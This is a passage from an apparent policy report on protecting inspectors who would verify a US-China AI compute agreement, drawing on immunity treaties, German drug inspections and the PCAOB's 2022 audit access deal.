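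Excluding the civil disputes makes the risk look smaller, but the remaining cases are more relevant to inspectors. An inspector's job is to look for things the host may want to hide, such as how many chips a military customer is renting. Most of the millions of foreigners who visit China each year without trouble don't ask about such things, so the rate of detentions and exit bans among ordinary visitors probably understates an inspector's risk. Official consent would reduce that risk, though the size of the reduction can't be calculated from these cases.

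### Why German states stopped sending drug inspectors

Germany's drug inspectors are a better comparison because they are officials who openly visit Chinese sites to check compliance. Before a company can import most medicines from China, a European authority normally has to inspect the factory and certify that it follows good manufacturing practice. The 16 German states carry out Germany's share of these inspections, and each site usually has to be reinspected about every three years.

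In December 2023, Berlin and other German states told the federal health ministry that the revised Chinese law worried them. They asked the ministry to help reduce the risks and to pass on their concerns to the responsible agencies. The ministry did not answer until early June 2024, when it referred them to the domestic intelligence service's leaflet on business trips to China and the foreign ministry's travel advice. It also recommended that inspectors state the purpose of their trip when applying for visas, so that China could raise any basic objections beforehand.

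Berlin's government did not think this was enough. In July 2024, it reported that it had suspended six inspections in China that year because it could not be certain that its inspectors would return safely (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Anti-Spionage-Gesetz in China*, 2024). It would not send staff without safeguards, such as extra security measures from the federal government or Chinese criteria exempting EU inspectors from the anti-espionage law. By August, four states had called off routine trips, according to Paternoster (2024).

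Drug manufacturers feared shortages, especially of antibiotics and painkillers, and asked the federal government to get similar confirmation from Beijing that the law would not affect inspectors. Qualifyze's *New State Secrets and Data Security laws* describes industry hopes for a "Letter of Intent" that would explicitly exempt factory inspections from the espionage rules.

China does not appear to have published such a letter or any other exemption. Its officials have generally answered foreign concerns about the law by saying that people who obey it have nothing to worry about. The states wanted to know what obeying it involved, and this answer did not tell them. The Bundestag document reports that the federal government regularly raised the law's possible effects with Beijing, but it does not record a Chinese reply. It also mentions notifying Chinese authorities of trips in advance as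 a possible precaution. Advance notice would suit routine AI inspections but not challenge inspections.

Germany also tried to manage with fewer visits. Inspectors carried out some assessments remotely, and lawmakers changed the drug law so that Germany could recognize inspections that partner countries conducted in China. Opposition members complained that the change covered finished medicines but not their active ingredients, and would not help if the partner countries also stopped sending inspectors.

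German inspections never stopped entirely. Officials made 18 on-site inspections between July 2023 and the end of July 2024. Before the revised law, they averaged about 25 a year, excluding the pandemic, a rate that would have produced about 27 in those 13 months. The six trips that the state of Berlin suspended could account for two-thirds of the shortfall. The federal government told parliament in August that it knew of no canceled trips, although Berlin had disclosed its suspensions weeks earlier. The government may have distinguished between suspending a trip and canceling it, or the states may not have told it. It is unclear when Berlin and the other states that had stopped inspections resumed them.

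No arrest of an inspector had prompted the fear. Pharmaceutical Technology and CPHI Online's *Western pharma groups warn of supply disruptions over China anti-spy law* both reported that China had not detained any Western drug inspectors, and there seems to be no report of such a detention since. Both mentioned the Astellas arrest, which had made foreign companies more cautious. As of August 2024, the German government knew of no German official, company or citizen who had faced measures under the revised law. Eighteen trips are too few to show that the risk was negligible. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance of serious trouble, there would still have been about a 15 percent chance of all 18 going smoothly.

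## What immunities would protect inspectors, and whom would they leave exposed?

Diplomats and weapons inspectors have stronger protection than the letter the German drug inspectors wanted from Beijing, because treaties give them immunity from action by the host country's police and courts. An inspector with this immunity who obtained a state secret outside the terms of her agreement would still have broken Chinese law, but China could not try her unless her government or agency waived her immunity. The Chinese engineer who told her the secret would have no immunity.

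### From a letter to full immunity

In a letter of assurance, a ministry explains how it expects the law to apply to a visitor. The letter would help show good faith if something went wrong. But a letter from the health or technology ministry probably would not bind the MSS, and the issuing ministry could withdraw it.

Immunity for official acts covers only what people do as part of their job. Consular officers have roughly this status under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which China joined in July 1979, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Vienna Convention on Consular Relations* (1979). The convention lets police arrest a consular officer for a grave crime if a judicial authority orders it, and espionage would surely count. An inspector with the same status could spend months in custody while her government argued that her questions were official acts.

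Full diplomatic immunity avoids that argument. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the host country may not arrest, detain or prosecute a diplomat, whatever the diplomat has done. The convention allows lawsuits against diplomats only in a few private matters, such as inheritances.

The treaties also use the word "inviolable", which means that the host's officials may not search, seize or otherwise interfere with the person or thing it describes. An inspector would need this protection for her notes and laptop as well as herself.

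### What weapons inspectors get

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest model for AI inspections, because its inspectors visit commercial plants as well as military sites. Part II of its Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site titles *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, gives members of an inspection team a diplomat's protection from arrest and prosecution from arrival to departure. They must respect local law, but this does not reduce their immunity. If the host thinks they have abused their immunity, it consults the Director-General, who heads the inspecting organization. Only the Director-General can waive an inspector's immunity, and the waiver must be explicit.

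Nuclear inspectors have somewhat weaker protection. The *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959, text from the Centre for International Law) gives IAEA staff immunity for official acts. Staff on inspection duty are also immune from arrest and seizure of their baggage, but only "so far as is necessary" for their work. A host country that suspected an inspector of spying could argue that spying was not part of her work and so was not protected.

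| | Diplomats (Vienna Convention) | Nuclear inspectors (IAEA agreement) | Chemical weapons inspectors (Verification Annex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Never | Not while immunity is necessary for the work | Not between arrival and departure |
| Prosecution | Full immunity | Immunity for official acts | Full immunity during the visit |
| Papers | Inviolable | Inviolable, subject to agreed security precautions | Inviolable |
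| After leaving | Immunity for official acts | Immunity for official acts | Immunity for official acts |
| Who can waive immunity | The sending government | The agency | The Director-General |

None of these texts mentions exit bans. The Verification Annex requires the host to ensure the team's safe conduct to a point of exit, so the host would have a poor case for imposing an exit ban on the grounds that it is not detention. Still, China uses exit bans often enough that an AI agreement should forbid them by name.

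### What China has accepted

China has joined all three regimes, and its reservations hardly affect the immunities. Its remaining reservation to the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations concerns papal envoys, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*. It withdrew its reservations about immunity for embassies' technical and service staff in September 1980, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1980).

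China accepted the IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities* in July 1984. Its only reservation in the IAEA's list rejects the role of the International Court of Justice in settling disputes. In 2018 China clarified that it did not object to the rest of the article on abuse of immunity, under which the state and the agency first try to settle the matter by consultation. Unlike Chile, Indonesia and Pakistan, among others, China did not limit or exclude immunity for its own nationals.

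China made political declarations on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and 1997. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag tot verbod van de ontwikkeling, de produktie, de aanleg van voorraden*, China was "firmly opposed to any act of abusing the verification provisions" that endangered its sovereignty and security. The declarations show what Beijing fears from challenge inspections, but they do not withhold any immunity.

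An AI inspector could not simply rely on these treaties. The IAEA agreement and the Verification Annex cover only those organizations' inspectors, and the Vienna Convention mainly covers people posted to an embassy. Article 22 of China's 1986 regulations on diplomatic privileges partly fills this gap. It gives visiting foreign officials the immunity and inviolability "necessary" for their stay, but does not say how much immunity is necessary. To qualify, officials need either a Chinese diplomatic visa or a diplomatic passport from a country with which China has waived visas for such passports. An ordinary visa for official business would not be enough.

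Article 22 also covers any other foreign visitor the Chinese government agrees to protect in this way. Beijing could therefore protect AI inspectors without waiting for a treaty. A letter of assurance that expressly invoked Article 22 would be worth much more than the one German industry had hoped for. It would be sensible for the letter to specify full immunity from arrest and prosecution, to avoid later arguments about what was necessary.

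Under Article 27 of the regulations, treaties and bilateral agreements on diplomatic privileges take precedence, so an AI agreement could give inspectors more protection. But Article 26 allows China to reduce the protection it gives a country's officials if that country gives Chinese officials less. The United States could not expect full immunity for American inspectors in Inner Mongolia if it offered Chinese inspectors in Tennessee immunity only for official acts.

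Governments could also post inspectors to their embassies as diplomats or technical staff, which would immediately bring them under the Vienna Convention. This would work less well for an international body, since it has no embassy. Embassy postings might also make the inspectors look more like spies, because intelligence officers often work under diplomatic cover.

### Laptops, instruments and notes

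The Verification Annex protects samples and "approved equipment", a term that can include recording materials. The organization calibrates the equipment, keeps it in its custody and protects it against tampering. At the border, the host may check, in the inspectors' presence, that each item matches its description and carries the right seals and documents, and may exclude any item that does not. After this check, the host may not restrict the team from bringing the rest onto the site.

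This procedure would deal with much of the risk from China's ban on unauthorized espionage equipment, but it would be harder to apply to a computer than to a chemical detector. Chinese officials would want to know whether a laptop could secretly copy files, and they could not learn that from a seal on the case. If the officials examined the software, the inspectors would worry that the officials had altered it. Both sides could instead test a program beforehand and record its digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the whole program that changes if anyone alters the program. They could then check at the border that the fingerprint still matched.

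Ordinary diplomatic baggage rules would not fully protect data. Article 18 of the 1986 regulations lets officials open a diplomat's bag, with the diplomat or a representative present, if they have serious grounds to think it contains something that Chinese law bars from export. That could include a drive holding an uncleared compute log. The regulations also make a diplomat's papers inviolable, so the two rules would conflict. An AI agreement would need to state that inspection records are inviolable in whatever form inspectors carry them, and that China has already cleared the listed records for export. Without that clearance, the inspector could keep the log, but the company that gave it to her might still face a fine.

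China would want to know exactly what inspectors were taking off the site. The Verification Annex requires them to give the host a list of the copies and other material they are removing, and a host representative countersigns the document. The host can also ask for copies of the data the organization has gathered about the host's facilities. These rules would help Chinese officials detect a log that inspectors should not have, and would give the inspectors proof that they had hidden nothing.

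The state that requests a challenge inspection may also send an observer. The annex gives observers the same personal immunity as inspectors but does not protect their samples or equipment. An American observer at a Chinese site would therefore be safer not bringing her own devices.

### Who decides what is official?

Immunity for official acts matters most after an inspector goes home, because it is the only immunity she keeps. Suppose that at dinner after a site visit she asks an engineer which customers rent the newest chips. She might consider the question part of the inspection, while the Ministry of State Security might call it private spying. Full immunity would protect her in either case during her visit, but two years later her safety could depend on whether the question counted as an official act.

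In a 1999 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice considered who should decide whether a United Nations expert acted officially. Companies had sued Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer and UN expert on judicial independence, in Malaysia over a magazine interview. The court advised that when the UN secretary-general finds that an expert acted officially, national courts may set the finding aside only for the most compelling reasons. It concluded that Cumaraswamy had given the interview in his official role.

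A similar rule would help AI inspectors, but China has refused to accept the International Court of Justice's decisions as binding under the IAEA agreement. In 2018 the United States announced that it was leaving the protocol that lets the court settle disputes under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. A US-China agreement would probably have to use a joint commission instead. The agreement could make the inspectorate's certificate decisive unless the commission unanimously disagrees, and allow the inspector to leave China while the commission considers her case.

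Negotiators could also reduce disputes by defining official acts broadly. The definition should include informal conversations, follow-up questions and honest mistakes about the limits of the mandate. Beijing would want some limit in return, since the Verification Annex forbids inspectors to go beyond their mandate. The definition might reasonably exclude secret recording, payments to staff and work for an intelligence agency. But no wording could prevent officials from inventing evidence that an inspector had done one of these things.

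### The lawful answer to a suspected spy

If a country suspects a diplomat of spying, it can declare the diplomat *persona non grata*, or unwelcome, at any time and without giving a reason. The diplomat's government must then bring the person home. Without this power to expel, a government would be reluctant to give foreigners full immunity.

The chemical weapons rules make removal slower. A state has 30 days to reject an inspector the organization proposes. It can object to an accepted inspector later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days, and the state may not remove anyone from a team once it has received notice of the inspection. If China objected on March 1 and received notice of an inspection on March 20, the inspector could still take part.

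These restrictions stop a host from removing the only specialist who understands a suspicious log. The MSS would find them hard to accept if it had real evidence against that specialist. An AI agreement could let China suspend an inspector immediately, provided the team already included an approved substitute with the same skills. The suspended inspector would leave the country, and the rest of the team would continue the inspection.

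The Verification Annex partly guards against a host that keeps rejecting inspectors. It requires each state to accept enough inspectors for the organization to rotate its teams, and the Director-General can take a shortage to the Executive Council, but it sets no minimum number. Scher and colleagues would require both the inspected and the requesting government to approve each challenge inspection team from lists prepared beforehand. Their draft requires the host to grant access within 24 hours of the council's call, which would not leave time to replace a missing expert. A fixed minimum for each specialty would be more useful than a general duty to accept enough inspectors.

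Officials who never enter the data center would also need protection. The draft lets officials from a party to the agreement watch the site for 24 hours and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. Foreigners stopping cars outside a suspected military site would be in at least as much danger as the inspectors inside, so the immunity clause should name them too.

### Inspectors with family roots in China

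Under the Vienna Convention and Article 21 of the 1986 regulations, diplomats who are nationals or permanent residents of the host country have immunity and inviolability only for official acts. This limit might apply to a foreign inspector with Chinese permanent residence. It might also apply to an American of Chinese origin whom the authorities still considered a Chinese citizen, since China does not recognize dual nationality.

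The Verification Annex has no such exception. It gives every accepted member of a team the same immunity, and the organization sends each state the names and nationalities of the people it proposes. An AI agreement could copy this and add a rule that when China accepts an inspector, it agrees to treat her as a national of the sending country alone in all matters connected with her visits. Any dispute about her nationality would then have to come up before she traveled.

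An inspector's relatives in China would remain exposed. Under the 1986 regulations, even an accredited diplomat's family members receive immunity only if they live in the diplomat's household and are not Chinese citizens. A clause could forbid reprisals against an inspector's relatives, but it could not make Chinese citizens immune from their own police in every other matter, so some inspectors might reasonably prefer not to go.

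### Contractors and former inspectors

An inspectorate might hire outside engineers to identify chips or test models, because few government officials have those skills. The IAEA agreement treats these engineers as "experts on missions" and gives them immunity from arrest to the extent their work requires. But its rule against expelling people for official activities covers only the agency's staff, not these experts. The Verification Annex avoids the problem by allowing only accepted inspectors and inspection assistants to carry out verification. Assistants, who can include interpreters, have the same immunity as inspectors.

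An AI agreement should follow the annex and put every contractor on the list by name. The contractors' employers would still be exposed. If an American chip company lent two engineers to an inspection, their immunity would not cover the company's sales staff in Shanghai. Hiring from firms with no business in China would be safer, but the engineers who know Chinese data centers best may work for firms that do business there.

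Interpreters whom the inspectorate recruited in China would have less protection. The IAEA agreement excludes locally recruited staff on hourly pay from its definition of officials. The Verification Annex allows the host to supply interpreters, but they would not be members of the team and so would have no immunity. An inspectorate would do better to bring its own interpreters.

A former inspector who returned to China as a tourist would no longer be protected from arrest. All three treaties preserve immunity for past official acts, but Article 22 of the 1986 regulations applies only during the stay, so an inspector who had relied on that article alone might have no immunity left. Canada argued in 2019 that its diplomat on leave, Michael Kovrig, still had some immunity. China's foreign ministry replied that he had none because he had entered on an ordinary passport and a business visa.

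An agreement could bar China from detaining former inspectors, questioning them about their inspection work or stopping them from leaving the country. It could not protect them from an unrelated accusation, which might be true. They would be safest staying away from China for some years, or travelling there only after telling their old agency and getting written confirmation from the Chinese side.

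### The engineer who answers the question

Chinese employees would face the greatest danger. Inspectors' immunity would not cover them, so an engineer could go to prison for a conversation that would only get the inspector expelled. The Verification Annex lets inspectors interview any of a site's staff in front of a host-government representative, but it does not protect employees who answer. The representative may object that a question is irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists, the question goes to the government in writing, and the inspectors can record a refusal in their report.

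The official's presence would make staff less candid, but it could also give them a legal defense if the agreement treated the official's silence as permission. If the official had not objected to a question, Chinese law would have to treat the answer as authorized, even if it later turned out to contain a state secret. China would need to put this in its own law or in a binding instruction to the MSS and prosecutors, because an engineer could not safely rely on a promise between governments that a local state security office had never seen.

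Inspectors could also send the company technical questions in writing and let it choose who replies. This would suit questions about how a log records failed jobs, but it would be less useful for discovering an undeclared training run, because the managers who hid the run would probably write the reply.

Whistleblowers could not use either safeguard, because they would have to contact inspectors without an official present. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, mistreating whistleblowers or disclosing protected identities without authorization would be a violation. Other governments would then have a right to complain, but they would first have to learn what had happened. An employer could deny an engineer a promotion, or the authorities could take her passport, without mentioning the inspection. Inspectors could ask to see the same staff again a year later, which would make a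 disappearance hard to hide, but they would be unlikely to notice damage to someone's career.

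## How did American audit inspectors gain access in 2022?

China has already conceded once in a dispute with Washington over secrecy and inspection. For more than a decade, it kept American officials from inspecting the accounting firms that audit US-listed Chinese companies, citing national security. In autumn 2022, more than 30 staff from an American agency spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reading those firms' papers and questioning their accountants, and the agency announced that it had complete access.

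### Why the auditors' papers mattered

Companies that sell shares to the American public must publish accounts that an independent auditor has checked. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to check the auditors. Its inspectors pick some of an accounting firm's audits and read the working papers, which record what the auditors tested, what evidence they found and what they concluded. Inspectors need these papers to judge whether an audit was done carefully.

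The PCAOB inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions. Before the 2022 deal, mainland China and Hong Kong were the only two that had not given it access, according to Bloomberg News' *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*.

Working papers can include contracts, bank records and customer lists, and Chinese officials argued that some of them involved national security. The 2009 secrecy rules that Ernst & Young later cited in Hong Kong gave this objection legal force. *柳暗花明*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2022), explains that the rules required companies to report foreign on-site inspections or get approval beforehand, and put Chinese authorities in charge of the inspections. Mainland audit firms therefore withheld their papers from American regulators.

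The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, first put pressure on the audit firms. In December 2012 it brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC, and against a fifth firm, for refusing to hand over papers on Chinese companies under investigation. The firms replied that Chinese law forbade them to comply. In January 2014 an administrative judge rejected this defense and suspended the four big affiliates from auditing US-listed companies for six months.

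The suspension never took effect. The four firms appealed, and in February 2015 they settled for $500,000 each and agreed to supply documents through the CSRC, China's securities regulator. The SEC had reason to settle, because American companies with large Chinese operations depended on the same affiliates for part of their audits. The settlement covered only investigations of particular companies, not the PCAOB's routine inspections.

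Diplomats made slow progress on access. A PCAOB delegation watched the CSRC inspect one of the big four firms in October 2012. A memorandum in May 2013 let China pass on working papers for investigations, provided they contained no state secrets. The two sides then tried a pilot inspection of one mainland firm. The PCAOB decided early on that China was not allowing enough access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). But a CSRC official quoted by Xinhua in 2020 cited the same pilot as proof of cooperation, and said that China had repeatedly proposed joint inspections since 2019.

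According to Xue and colleagues, the deadlock arose because the PCAOB wanted to enter China to inspect the firms, alone or jointly, while the Chinese authorities wanted it to rely entirely on their supervision.

China strengthened its legal position with a revised Securities Law, in force since March 2020. Article 177 bars foreign securities regulators from directly investigating or collecting evidence on the mainland. It also forbids anyone to send documents about securities business abroad without consent from the CSRC and the other competent departments. But the article allows the CSRC to set up cooperation with foreign regulators, so Beijing could later make a deal without changing the law. Article 36 of the Data Security Law leaves similar room for a deal.

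### A deadline for about 200 companies

In December 2020 the United States enacted the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB found for three years in a row that a foreign government was preventing it from fully inspecting the company's auditor. The companies could not remove the obstacle themselves, so the act gave them a strong reason to lobby Beijing.

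The PCAOB made its first such finding about mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. The Congressional Research Service estimated that about 200 Chinese companies, worth about $1.3 trillion, traded on American exchanges. By the end of August 2022, the SEC had formally identified more than 160 companies that would face a ban in 2024 if nothing changed, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight of registered accounting* (2022). A bill that had passed the Senate would have brought the deadline forward to 2023.

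The CSRC had condemned the act in 2020, while it was still a bill, for politicizing securities regulation. Its position changed in spring 2022. In March the SEC named the first companies at risk, and Chinese shares in New York fell sharply. About a week later a committee under Vice-Premier Liu He promised to work on a concrete plan for cooperation. In April the CSRC proposed dropping the rule that Chinese authorities do most of the inspecting and foreign regulators rely on the results. It also began passing on documents the PCAOB had requested for three new investigations.

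American officials kept up the pressure. In a May speech summarized in *China-Based Companies* (2022), YJ Fischer, the SEC's head of international affairs, called the claim that auditors had to withhold papers for national security reasons "questionable at best". But she also suggested, as the Beijing lawyer Li Shoushuang reported, that companies China considered too sensitive could leave American exchanges voluntarily, so that the others could comply in full and stay.

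Five of China's largest state-owned companies, including the oil producers PetroChina and Sinopec, announced on August 12 that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The two governments signed their agreement two weeks later.

### What the Statement of Protocol promised

The PCAOB, the CSRC and China's Ministry of Finance signed the Statement of Protocol on August 26, 2022. Neither government has published the text, reportedly because China asked to keep it confidential, so its terms are known only from each side's summaries.

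The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement lists three main provisions. The PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect and which possible violations to investigate. Its staff would see complete working papers and keep whatever they needed. They could also directly interview and take formal testimony from everyone involved in an audit. The SEC named a fourth provision, which would let the PCAOB share what it learned with the SEC.

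Chinese officials described the same agreement rather differently, as the table shows. For the official statements, the table relies on summaries by Xue and colleagues, the Congressional Research Service and Davis Polk.

| Matter | American description | Chinese description |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of audits | The PCAOB decides without consulting China | The two sides discuss inspection plans beforehand |
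| Working papers | Inspectors see everything, with nothing withheld or blacked out | Chinese regulators obtain the papers and pass them on |
| Interviews | The PCAOB questions staff directly | Chinese officials take part and assist |
| Sensitive data | Inspectors can view all of it and keep what they need | Special procedures apply to personal and certain other data |
| Reciprocity | Little emphasis | China may inspect American firms on the same terms |

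Most of these descriptions are compatible. The PCAOB could choose an audit without asking anyone and then work out the dates with the CSRC. It could question a witness directly while a Chinese official sat in the room.

A "view only" procedure applied to restricted data, such as information that identified individuals. Inspectors could read this data in full but would not routinely copy it. According to JD Supra's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection*, the PCAOB had used similar procedures in other countries, and it could still keep restricted data that it needed to support a finding. An AI agreement could treat customer names in a compute log the same way. Inspectors would read them on site and copy them only if a particular job looked like a violation.

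The two sides contradicted each other on national security. The SEC said the agreement did not allow anyone to withhold or redact information in audit papers "for any reason". *Cooperation and win-win results*, an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, said companies did not have to provide papers related to China's national economic security. Both statements could be true only if the audit papers contained no such information.

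China also kept the inspectors off the mainland. They worked in Hong Kong, which has its own legal system, so the American staff did not collect evidence in the territory that Article 177 covers. The mainland's pandemic quarantine, still in force that autumn, may have been another reason. The audit papers had to be brought to Hong Kong, and the South China Morning Post reported that China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection.

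AI inspectors could likewise review compute logs, contracts and electricity bills in a Hong Kong reading room, although the mainland's data laws treat a transfer to Hong Kong as an export. They would still have to count chips on site.

### The test in Hong Kong

To test whether China would keep the agreement, the PCAOB chose two firms to inspect, KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PwC in Hong Kong. It told neither the firms nor the Chinese authorities of its choice until after the signing. Its staff were due in Hong Kong by mid-September, so the firms had around three weeks to prepare. The test is therefore no evidence that China would accept a challenge inspection at 24 hours' notice.

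According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), inspectors looked for the types of audit that China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. They first chose three audits at one firm and two at the other, then added one at each firm in which the firm had done part of the work for another auditor. They chose an eighth after a firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork.

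The last addition shows that the list of audits could still change after the inspectors arrived, although the new audit belonged to a firm that China had already agreed to open. This is the most useful detail for AI inspectors, who would also need to follow up on what they learned on site.

The inspection team was more than twice the usual size, stayed about three weeks longer and read thousands of pages. To test whether it could keep documents, the PCAOB asked for one batch halfway through the fieldwork and another at the end, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines. PCAOB investigators had given the CSRC a list of witnesses on August 22, four days before the signing. The CSRC arranged for the witnesses to appear, and the investigators finished taking testimony on schedule on November 11.

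The PCAOB reported that it received everything it had asked for, on time and without redactions. The CSRC confirmed the good result but emphasized China's role, in a statement translated in The East is Read's *Beijing is happy about China-U.S. audit oversight cooperation, too*. The CSRC said the Americans had obtained the papers "through the Chinese regulator" and had interviewed staff with Chinese officials taking part. It also mentioned "proper treatment" of personal information and certain other data, without explaining what that meant.

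On December 15, 2022, the PCAOB withdrew its 2021 finding, which restarted the three-year count. Later that month, Congress shortened the period to two years. PCAOB chair Erica Williams stressed in the board's announcement (2022) that the decision concerned access and was not a "clean bill of health" for the firms. She also thanked the American embassy in Beijing and the consulate in Hong Kong for helping keep her staff safe. There seem to be no reports that China detained any of the inspectors or stopped them from leaving, though they were working outside the mainland.

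### Poor audits, large fines and later doubts

In reports published in May 2023, the PCAOB identified serious deficiencies in all four audits it had reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. It judged that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in any of the seven. Williams described the early findings as typical of first inspections elsewhere. They are also a reason to believe that the access was real, since a staged inspection would be unlikely to produce such poor results.

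In November 2023, the PCAOB fined PwC Hong Kong $4 million and PwC China $3 million for failing to stop staff from sharing answers to internal training tests, according to *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB's Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms* (Williams, 2023). More than 1,000 people had shared answers in Hong Kong and hundreds on the mainland. The PCAOB also fined the mainland firm Shandong Haoxin and four of its auditors a total of $940,000. Haoxin had promised a software company a favorable opinion before being hired, and then relied mainly on the previous auditor's draft papers. The largest earlier fine on a Chinese firm was $50,000.

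Williams attributed the PwC cases directly to what inspectors had learned in 2022. China kept cooperating even after these cases made it clear that access would lead to punishment. By the end of 2023, the PCAOB had inspected firms that audited 99 percent, by market value, of the US-listed companies in question. In March 2024, it penalized three partners at KPMG's Chinese firm.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives put the arrangement in doubt by voting to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. The Senate did not agree, but China had signed the protocol with the PCAOB by name, so abolition would have raised the question of whether China's promises carried over to the SEC. An AI agreement could avoid this problem if countries made their commitments to each other's governments and let each government choose its inspecting agency.

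American officials also began to suspect evasion. In December 2025 the PCAOB announced that it had penalized an American audit firm whose violations included failing to supervise an unregistered firm in China. The PCAOB's inspection powers cover firms that register with it, so if an American firm signs the audit but an unregistered Chinese firm does much of the work, inspectors may find little in the American firm's papers. An AI developer could similarly avoid inspection by moving a training run to a cloud provider that is not on the inspection list.

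In February 2026 SEC Chair Paul Atkins told senators that the PCAOB's new members would look into how good the access was. *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance on audit* (Roland, 2026) described a suspicion that China might be "gaming" the agreement. Atkins did not publicly identify any refusal or missing document.

The inspections have nevertheless continued, and American inspectors now work on the mainland. In October 2026 the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days there and watched an inspection in Shanghai. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that this was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the agency since the agreement. He also met the chairman of the CSRC and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the trip as part of an effort to sustain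 the agreement under closer scrutiny from Washington.

### Did the inspectors see any state secrets?

No public source identifies a state secret that the PCAOB's inspectors saw. In its 2022 explanation, unofficially copied in zichuninchina's *China and the United States sign an agreement to remove the risk*, the CSRC said that working papers generally do not include state secrets, because they are meant to show whether auditors properly checked a company's finances.

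In February 2023, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) and three other bodies, including the national secrecy administration, issued the final version of confidentiality rules they had proposed in April 2022. The rules, which took effect on March 31, 2023, require a company to get approval before it gives state secrets or work secrets to its auditor or a foreign regulator. The company must also tell the auditor in writing how it has handled such material. Auditors must keep working papers produced in mainland China on the mainland, and need approval to send them abroad.

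A company can therefore remove secrets before its auditor writes anything down, and an American inspector can later read the complete, unredacted audit papers without seeing any secrets. The final rules came after the 2022 test, but the 2009 rules already required approval for giving secrets to auditors, so some companies had probably screened their documents before the test. Davis Polk expected companies themselves to decide whether the information they gave their auditors contained secrets.

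Screening works reasonably well for audits. An auditor of a missile supplier needs to confirm that the customer exists and paid its bills, and can usually do so without learning how the missile works. Screening would do much more damage to an AI inspection. If an operator removed every military job from a compute log before the inspector arrived, she could miss a forbidden training run even if the rest of the log were complete and accurate.

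An AI inspector would need a way to check how much was missing. The operator could remove the customer's name and the purpose of each job but leave in the number of chips and the running time. The inspector could then add up all the jobs and compare the total with the site's capacity. The PCAOB's experience supports this arrangement only indirectly, because its inspectors did not have to account for information that companies had never given their auditors.

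Some Chinese specialists thought even the audit arrangement went too far. Che and Zuo (2023), in *中美中概股审计合作中的数据安全研究*, warned that important data might leave China and that American agencies might pass it on to others. They suggested that inspectors apply for documents in advance, that companies remove sensitive details, and that the authorities draw up a whitelist for audits. Chip inventories raise the same worry, so the PCAOB's right to share its findings with the SEC is a poor model for an AI agreement.

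The precedent is more encouraging for sensitive material that is not a state secret. According to the PCAOB, its inspectors saw full audit papers on large state-owned companies. China had withheld such papers for years on security grounds. Chinese officials had either exaggerated the danger or decided to accept it. They might also accept the risk of sharing compute logs from commercial data centers.

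But the state-owned companies in the sample were probably not the most sensitive. The Congressional Research Service noted in September 2022 that the PCAOB's first selections included no companies managed by the central government. The five companies that announced their departure in August all belonged to central state groups. The PCAOB did not name the companies whose audits it reviewed, so outsiders cannot tell how sensitive the audit papers were.

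### How far the threat of delisting explains the result

Williams said access was "only possible" because of the leverage Congress had created. She had an incentive to praise Congress, but the sequence of events supports her. Ten years of talks, a pilot inspection and a court-style case against the audit firms had not produced regular inspections. China began to concede within months of the first finding under the 2020 act. Lizárraga (2022), then an SEC commissioner, complained in *Statement On PCAOB’s Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms In China* that it had taken more than 15 years and an act of Congress to get what other countries routinely allowed.

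The CSRC says it had always wanted to settle the matter through cooperation, and it can point to the joint-inspection plans it offered from 2019. China's State Council reported that the CSRC sent the fourth plan in August 2020, which was four months before the act became law. But the Senate had passed the bill that May, so Beijing already knew the law was coming. The earlier proposals also seem to have left China with more control than the PCAOB would accept.

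The threat worked partly because China had a lot to lose. American stock markets were worth $52.2 trillion in 2022, about 2.6 times as much as those of mainland China and Hong Kong together, and Chinese companies still wanted to raise money in the United States. The threat was also more credible than the SEC's earlier case against the auditors, because the act required the SEC to ban trading once the PCAOB had made enough adverse findings, whereas the SEC could settle the earlier case if the consequences looked too painful. Beijing could also end the threat at any time by admitting the inspectors.

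The departure of the state-owned companies made it easier for China to grant access. WilmerHale's *Three Reasons the PCAOB's Agreement With China May Not Have Changed the* (2022) suggested that China might become more permissive once they had left. Two state airlines, China Eastern and China Southern, also left in early 2023. So the threat of delisting probably forced the deal, but China did not have to open the records it cared about most.

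The United States could accept those departures because a company that leaves an American exchange no longer sells shares there, so American investors no longer need the PCAOB to check its auditor. In an AI agreement, removing sensitive sites from inspection would make the deal easier to sign but much less useful, because the sites could still be used for banned training. If the army withdrew a cluster as powerful as 5,000 H100s, the cluster could reach the Scher draft's training-ban threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under five days, even at half speed.

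### What an AI agreement could offer or threaten

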